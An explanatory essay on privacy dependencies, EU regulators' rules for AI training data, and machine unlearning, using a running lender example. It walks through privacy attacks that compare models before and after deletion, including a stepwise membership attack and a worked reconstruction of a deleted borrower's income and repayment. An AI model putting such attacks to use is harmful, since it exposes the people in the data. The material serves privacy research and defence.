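Bob has no say in what Alice signs. In *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), Solon Barocas and Karen Levy describe three ways one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. The first is social ties, as when a sister's medical record reveals something about Alice. The second is similarity, as when the lender uses other beekeepers' records to predict whether Bob will repay. The third is difference, where other people's disclosures show how someone stands out. For example, if most applicants let the lender see their bank accounts, Bob's refusal may look suspicious.

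The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive Privacy*, argues that the second kind can wrong Bob. On his account, someone violates a person's predictive privacy by using many other people's data to predict sensitive information about him, against his will or without his knowledge, in a way that affects how he is treated. Mühlhoff also describes a "prediction gap" between what is known about a group and what is known about one member. If one beekeeper in ten defaults and the lender refuses Bob for that reason, it treats a fact about the group as a fact about him. The other beekeepers' consent can't justify this, because they can consent only for themselves, so Mühlhoff considers data protection a collective matter.

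Mühlhoff's definition of predictive privacy concerns the use of a prediction on a particular person. A study of smoking therefore violates nobody's predictive privacy, but an insurer might if it uses the study to guess whether an applicant will fall ill. This gives Mühlhoff an answer to the objection that his view makes all statistics suspect, an objection privacy researchers also raised in the census dispute.

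That answer exempts research but still covers most lending and insurance. Even a lender that knew nothing about Bob would have to set his interest rate from the average default rate of its past borrowers, so nobody can lend without making a judgment based on other people's data. The principle is more useful for deciding which predictions need a special justification, where it comes close to Wachter and Mittelstadt's demand that high-risk inferences be relevant and reliable. Asking for Bob's consent would add little, since an applicant who refuses to be scored will usually not get a loan.

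### How regulators treat the basis for training

On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which cover private companies that train models on data collected automatically from websites. According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the EDPB thinks developers will probably be unable to get consent, because they have no direct relationship with the people concerned and can rarely identify them. Publishing something online does not count as consent to scraping.

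That leaves legitimate interests, for which the developer must meet three conditions:

1. It has a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a conversational agent.
2. It needs the personal data for that purpose.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not take precedence.

In assessing the third condition, the EDPB considers whether a site used technical signals to refuse scraping and how hard it is for people to exercise their rights afterwards, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*. Another factor is that personal data is nearly impossible to remove from a trained model. The EDPB counts some measures in the developer's favor, such as filtering out sensitive categories, letting people opt out before collection, and testing whether the model reproduces its training text. Hengesbaugh notes in *Web scraping for generative AI is subject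 to the GDPR* that a developer must assess each case separately.

Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) finds a contradiction here. An output filter hides personal data but leaves it in the weights, so it shouldn't count as reducing the interference with people's rights. The EDPB also relies on a CJEU ruling that gave search engines some flexibility over sensitive data. A search engine can remove a result for one person on request, but a developer can't do the same with what a model has learned. The criticism is strongest for models whose weights are public. Filtering does lower the risk when people can reach a model only through a filtered service, though the experiments with filters show that some risk remains.

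The draft does not cover an organization's own data, so the lender's loan files fall outside it. The consultation closed on 30 October, and Reed Smith expects no final version before the end of 2026.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. According to the DPC's summary, *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), it dealt with about 180 products and services from companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. The summary lists two main concerns, the use of legitimate interests as the legal basis for training and the information that companies give to the people affected. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports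 a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of the supervision team's decisions involved problems with transparency. Some companies had reasons for saying little, since a fraudster who knows how a detection system works may be able to evade it. The DPC told companies that explaining afterwards doesn't make up for failing to inform people beforehand.

The DPC went further on 4 December 2026, in a statement about several companies that had planned to train models on private messages their AI agents could reach once a user connected an email or messaging account. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, and the companies have committed not to do it. Its reasoning extends to people who never used the agent. If Alice writes to a friend who has connected his account, she probably doesn't know that the agent exists. This is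 the first of Barocas and Levy's dependencies, and here a regulator has refused to let the friend's choice decide for Alice. The DPC also said that companies may train on sensitive data, such as health data, only in full compliance with the GDPR, and reminded people that they can opt out of training.

The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for training. In EAIF (2026), an industry group welcomes this and stresses that developers would still have to weigh people's interests and respect the right to object. noyb (2026) says a leaked proposal by Ireland's presidency of the EU Council puts AI companies' profits above Europeans' fundamental rights. The law professor Douwe Korff warns that other changes under discussion would weaken the right to object and the right to an effective remedy,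 according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a Swedish summary of his essay.

### When Alice withdraws

Suppose the lender trained on Alice's record with her consent, and she now withdraws it. The past training remains lawful, because withdrawal under the GDPR applies only to future processing. The lender must stop using her record for training and erase it, unless another legal ground applies, such as a duty to keep loan records for some years. Whether it must also change the model depends partly on whether the model is itself personal data.

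In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that machine learning researchers often assume the right to erasure covers trained models, while lawyers still debate it. They add that requiring an entire model to be erased at one person's request would be an extreme reading of that right, since the model was also trained on the data of thousands of other people.

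Withdrawal also affects strangers. Among the lender's 4,000 office workers, 400 defaulted. If half of those 400 withdraw and nobody else does, the default rate in the data falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the lender will underestimate the risk of lending to every office worker who applies. People with bad records have the most reason to withdraw, so a lender may prefer to rely on legitimate interests rather than consent, because it can sometimes reject an objection if it has compelling grounds.

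### Removing a record from a model

Deleting a person's record from the training data does not change the trained model's weights. Removing the record's influence from the model is called machine unlearning.

The surest way to remove the influence of Alice's data is to delete her row and train a new model on the rest. This takes seconds for a logistic regression, but for a large language model it can take as much computation as the original training. Retraining may also change the model's judgments about people unrelated to Alice, because the random choices in training alone can flip some predictions.

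A method called SISA reduces the computation needed to remove a record. As in PATE, the lender splits its 10,000 borrowers into, say, 100 groups and trains a separate model on each, but it combines the predictions without adding noise. When Alice withdraws, the lender retrains only her group's model, which was trained on 100 records. This removes her record's influence as completely as full retraining would. In the original design, the developer also saves each model at intervals during training, so retraining can start from the last version saved before her record was used.

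The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If *r* people withdraw at once and are spread at random over *k* groups, the lender has to retrain on average

k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^r)

models. With 100 groups, 10 withdrawals mean about 10 models, while 100 withdrawals mean about 63. Small groups suffer as well, because no single model sees more than a few of the lender's beekeepers. And a developer has to choose this design before training. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert an existing model, such as Meta's Llama 3, to it afterwards.

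Simple models allow a more direct method. In linear regression, let θ be the weights trained with Alice's record and θ′ the weights trained without it. Then

XᵀX (θ − θ′) = x_A (y_A − p_A)

where X is the table of all past borrowers including Alice, x_A lists her facts, y_A is the share she repaid and p_A is the share that the model without her would have predicted. The lender can calculate everything except θ′ from the old model and its records, then solve for θ′. The outcome is exactly the model it would have got by retraining.

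Neural networks have no such formula, so most methods for them are approximate. They adjust the weights to make the model behave as if it had never trained on Alice's record, for example by training it to do worse on that record while doing as well as before on the others. Some methods come with a mathematical proof that the resulting model resembles one retrained without the record. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all such proofs concern classifiers and are hard to extend to models that generate text. Most methods for those models only make certain outputs less likely.

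Bogen and colleagues warn against confusing removal with suppression. A chatbot that no longer prints Alice's phone number may still have it in its weights, and one retrained without her number could still produce it because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They also describe a person who has all her data removed while the data of people like her stays in. A user then gives the model her address and a few public facts, and it correctly infers something about her health. Unlearning has worked as intended, but the model can still judge her, like Bob, from the population pattern.

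### Checking that it worked

*SMI* (2026) explains that approximate unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained without the deleted data. But a lender that has retrained its model doesn't need an approximation. In practice, testers often use membership inference instead, checking whether the model's outputs still suggest that the deleted record was in the training data.

If the likelihood ratio attack doesn't flag an ordinary person, that is only weak evidence that their record no longer affects the model. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that her record still affects the model as much as before, and the attack doesn't flag her. If the attack works as well as it did on CIFAR-10, where it caught 8.4% of members, the chance falls only to about 48%, because the attack misses most members. If she were one of the few people it catches 99.9% of the time, the chance would fall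 to 0.1%. The test is therefore informative for the most exposed people and nearly useless for everyone else, who are also at less risk.

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) criticizes membership tests on individual records for requiring a lot of computation and extra assumptions. It tests deleted records as a group, which requires no further training or labels. This suits a company that removes thousands of records together, but a single person who withdraws learns nothing from it about their own record.

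Brännvall and colleagues point out that a test that finds no leak before release doesn't settle a later request for erasure either. When Alice withdraws, the lender could compare models trained with and without her row before erasing it, but she would still have to trust the lender's report of the result.

A developer could make deletion easier to prove by making the model behave visibly differently on the deleted record. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that a difference large enough to prove deletion is also large enough to show an outsider whose record the developer deleted. A chatbot that answers every question about Alice with the same stock refusal, or assigns her file a far lower probability than ordinary text, reveals that her record was deleted. The paper proposes widening the difference inside the weights, where an auditor can measure it, and masking it in the answers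 customers receive. An attacker who obtains the weights could presumably measure it too.

### How deletion exposes the person who left

An observer who sees the lender's scores before and after a deletion can learn things they couldn't learn from either set alone. The table shows this for the group averages, assuming that Alice defaulted and nothing else changed.

| Alice's group | Score with her record | Score after deletion | What someone who saw only the first score needs to know | What someone who saw both needs to know |
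|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five beekeepers | 20% | 0% | That the other four repaid | That she is the one who left |
| 4,001 office workers, exact scores | 10.0225% | 10.0000% | How the other 4,000 loans ended | That she is the one who left |
| 4,001 office workers, rounded scores | 10% | 10% | Learns nothing about her | Learns nothing about her |

For the office worker with exact scores, the first model was almost perfectly safe, and the deletion created the leak.

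Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested this on real models. For Alice, their attack would work as follows:

1. The attacker collects similar records, trains a shadow model on some of them, and then trains further models that each leave out one record.
2. He submits each omitted record to the model that had it and the model that didn't, and keeps both answers. He does the same with records that neither model trained on.
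3. He trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer pairs apart.
4. He submits Alice's record to the lender's old and new models and gives the classifier both answers.

An ordinary membership test did about as well as guessing against a decision tree that generalized well, with an AUC near 0.5. The attack that compared the model before and after deletion had an AUC of 0.89, and in 85% of cases it assigned higher confidence to the record's true status than the ordinary test did. The improvement over the ordinary test was largest for models that barely overfit, which otherwise protect people best.

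Grouping deletions gives limited protection. Chen and colleagues report that the attack still worked when the model's owner deleted several people's records together, and when the owner added new records at the same time. Showing only the predicted label stopped the attack, as did differential privacy and flattening the scores with the temperature setting, but showing only the highest score did not.

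With linear regression, the attacker can go further and recover Alice's whole record, because the equation the lender used to remove her also works for someone who has both sets of weights. Suppose the model predicts repayment from income alone, and the attacker multiplies the change in the weights by XᵀX. If Alice earned €60,000 and repaid nothing, and the new model predicts 95% repayment for her, he gets two numbers, −0.95 and −57. Dividing the second by the first gives 60, her income in thousands. Adding −0.95 to the new model's prediction for that income gives 0, the share she repaid.

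The attacker needs XᵀX, which depends on how the borrowers' incomes are distributed, but he can estimate it from similar data. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstructions for linear regression and good ones for linear models built on a network's internal values. Deleting one record at a time can therefore be riskiest in the simplest models, which lenders often prefer because they are easy to explain.

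Deletion leaks information about the deleted data in larger models too. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) compares ways of rebuilding deleted images. For chest X-rays, a basic method reached a similarity of 0.50 to the original, and a method that used the weights from before and after the deletion reached 0.90.

For text, *TRACE* (2026) attacked a language model after an approximate method had removed certain passages. The table gives the attack's scores for exact reconstruction, and higher scores are worse for the people in the deleted text.

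| How the developer removed the passages | Attacker's access | Exact reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate unlearning | White-box | 51.25 |
| Approximate unlearning | Black-box | 27.50 |
| Full retraining | Not specified | 5.00 |

Full retraining leaves far less evidence of the deleted text, probably because it changes the whole model, while an approximate method makes targeted changes that reveal what was deleted. The models in this comparison went through their training data four times, which tends to increase memorization, so a model trained on each passage once might leak less.

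### How deletion exposes the people who stay

Alice may accept the risk that her deletion request exposes her, but it can also expose someone else. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. Suppose five beekeepers earn €20,000, €28,000, €40,000, €50,000 and €60,000, and the lender publishes the middle value, €40,000. Alice, who earns €50,000, asks for deletion. If the lender then publishes the lower of the two middle values among the remaining four incomes, it reveals that someone earns €28,000, which Alice couldn't have learned without deleting her own record.

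A median reveals a real person's income even before anyone leaves, so Cohen and colleagues construct a statistic that the lender could publish once with differential privacy, but that becomes unsafe if the lender republishes it after every deletion. The data are a list of ID numbers, and the statistic counts how many distinct numbers appear a number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has already entered every possible ID number, each a multiple of three times. To find out how many members of a group are real borrowers, he deletes two of his copies of each number in that group. Numbers that only he entered now leave a remainder of 1, and numbers that also belong to a borrower leave a remainder of 2, so the new count is the number of borrowers in the group. He then deletes a third copy of each number and repeats the process with another group. With enough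 counts he can rebuild nearly the whole list of borrowers, even if each count is slightly wrong.

No lender publishes such a statistic, and the first version of the attack needs far more fake records than real ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a modified task, the number of records an attacker must control grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. The result matters mainly for the standard by which researchers judge unlearning, because perfect retraining meets that standard and still allows the attack. Cohen and colleagues propose that someone who sees the first model and then requests deletions should learn nothing more about the remaining people than the first model and the deleted records already reveal. Many useful systems satisfy this rule, including one that publishes an exact sum.

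Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, removed the training records most exposed to a membership attack and found that other records, which had been safe, became exposed to the same attack. They warn that unlearning could therefore harm the privacy of other users.

Deleting one person's record can expose another's. If Alice and Carol are the only beekeepers in the training data, each record counts for half of the score the model gives a beekeeper. When Alice withdraws, Carol's record alone determines that score. A developer who deletes the most exposed records to protect people can cause the same problem. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defenses without a rigorous guarantee are unlikely to work.

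Deletion can reveal whose data remains in a model, because it can change predictions about strangers more than predictions about the people who stay. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, removed 5% of the training images and compared the effect on 100 remaining training images and 100 images it had never trained on. Predictions tended to change more for the unseen images, because the network had memorized the remaining training images and its predictions for them stayed confident. The comparison is small, but it suggests that a customer who scores the same people before and after a deletion could identify likely members of the training data by looking for scores that barely moved. A purpose-built membership test would work better, and the paper also finds that access to both models increases the risk for people whose data remains.

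### Copies that deletion doesn't reach

Even perfect unlearning changes only the model the lender applies it to. It doesn't change weights a partner has downloaded, scores someone has saved, or a student model a customer trained on those scores, possibly without the lender's knowledge.

The GDPR requires an organization that erases personal data to tell everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The duty is fairly clear if a chatbot has given out Alice's phone number, though the operator of a public chatbot rarely knows who copied it. Most of Bob's scores are not Alice's personal data, so the lender would have no duty to tell his bank or broker that her record once affected them. Bob would also usually be left with the decision that the old model produced, so if Alice's withdrawal lowers the model's estimate of beekeepers' risk to 0%,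 he would have to apply again to benefit.

### Orders to delete whole models

Regulators sometimes order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The company had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. It had to delete the photos, as well as the models and algorithms it had built with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app for children had collected without their parents' permission. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell third parties to delete images from its face recognition system and any algorithms developed from them.

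According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, European authorities may also order a model erased if it was trained unlawfully, depending on the circumstances.

An order to delete the whole model avoids most of the difficulties with unlearning, because there is no new model to compare with the old one and nobody has to verify what remains in the weights. This blunt remedy suits cases where a company should never have had the data, but it doesn't fit a lender that trained lawfully on 10,000 people, one of whom has since withdrawn her consent. The order may also miss student models that customers trained on the model's answers, unless the authority knows about them.

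### Does a small influence need erasing?

Erasure from a model does a good deal to protect people from observers who didn't keep its old outputs. After the lender deletes Alice's record, every customer who arrives later sees only the new score. If the beekeepers' score is 0% from now on, a neighbor who signs up next year can't tell that Alice defaulted. The reconstruction scores for text also fell from 51 to 5 when the developer retrained the model instead of adjusting its weights. Erasure does little against an observer who kept the old outputs, because it can't take back answers the model has already given. It also doesn't reach copies of the model, and it can expose Alice or Carol more than leaving the model alone would.

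The opposite claim is that a record with little influence needs no erasure. *When unlearning is free* (2025) tested this on three image collections and a set of questions from Yahoo Answers. Leaving low-influence records off the list to unlearn made unlearning faster, and the paper concludes that membership tests support the safety of doing so. The group averages also support the claim. If an office worker's default changes a score from 10.00% to 10.02%, her record is harder to detect from the old model alone than by comparing it with a retrained one, so retraining at once for her alone would not protect her privacy.

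This argument has weak points. The membership tests in that study measured average accuracy, which can hide the exposure of a few people. The developer also has to estimate each record's influence correctly, and an estimate from the last layer of a network misses most memorization. Influence also changes over time, so a record that was harmless when the data included 40 beekeepers may determine the score once the others have withdrawn.

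Small influences from individual records can also add up. Suppose 60 of the lender's 100 translators withdraw. Each of them changes the translators' default rate by at most one point, so the lender might ignore each request. But together the 60 records could account for up to 60 points of the score. If the lender ignored all 60 requests, it would be judging new translators mostly from the records of people who had withdrawn.

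Differential privacy gives the claim its strongest support. Cohen and colleagues mention the option of training once with a very small ε and then ignoring all later removal requests. At ε = 0.1, a model trained with one person's record is almost indistinguishable from one trained without it, so there is hardly anything to erase. For the 60 translators together, the limit is ε = 6, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of up to about 400. The lender could therefore keep the model while requests are few and replace it before they accumulate.

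Legally, the model's weights are exempt from the right to erasure only if nobody can use the model to learn anything meaningful about Alice. Even then, the lender still has to delete her row from the training data. For an ordinary borrower in a large group, the lender can reasonably delete the row at once and let her influence disappear at the next scheduled retraining, with scores rounded so that the change doesn't show. If Alice is the only beekeeper in the data, her default will keep determining other beekeepers' scores until the model is retrained. Retraining immediately ends that, but anyone who has been watching the scores will see when her data was removed.
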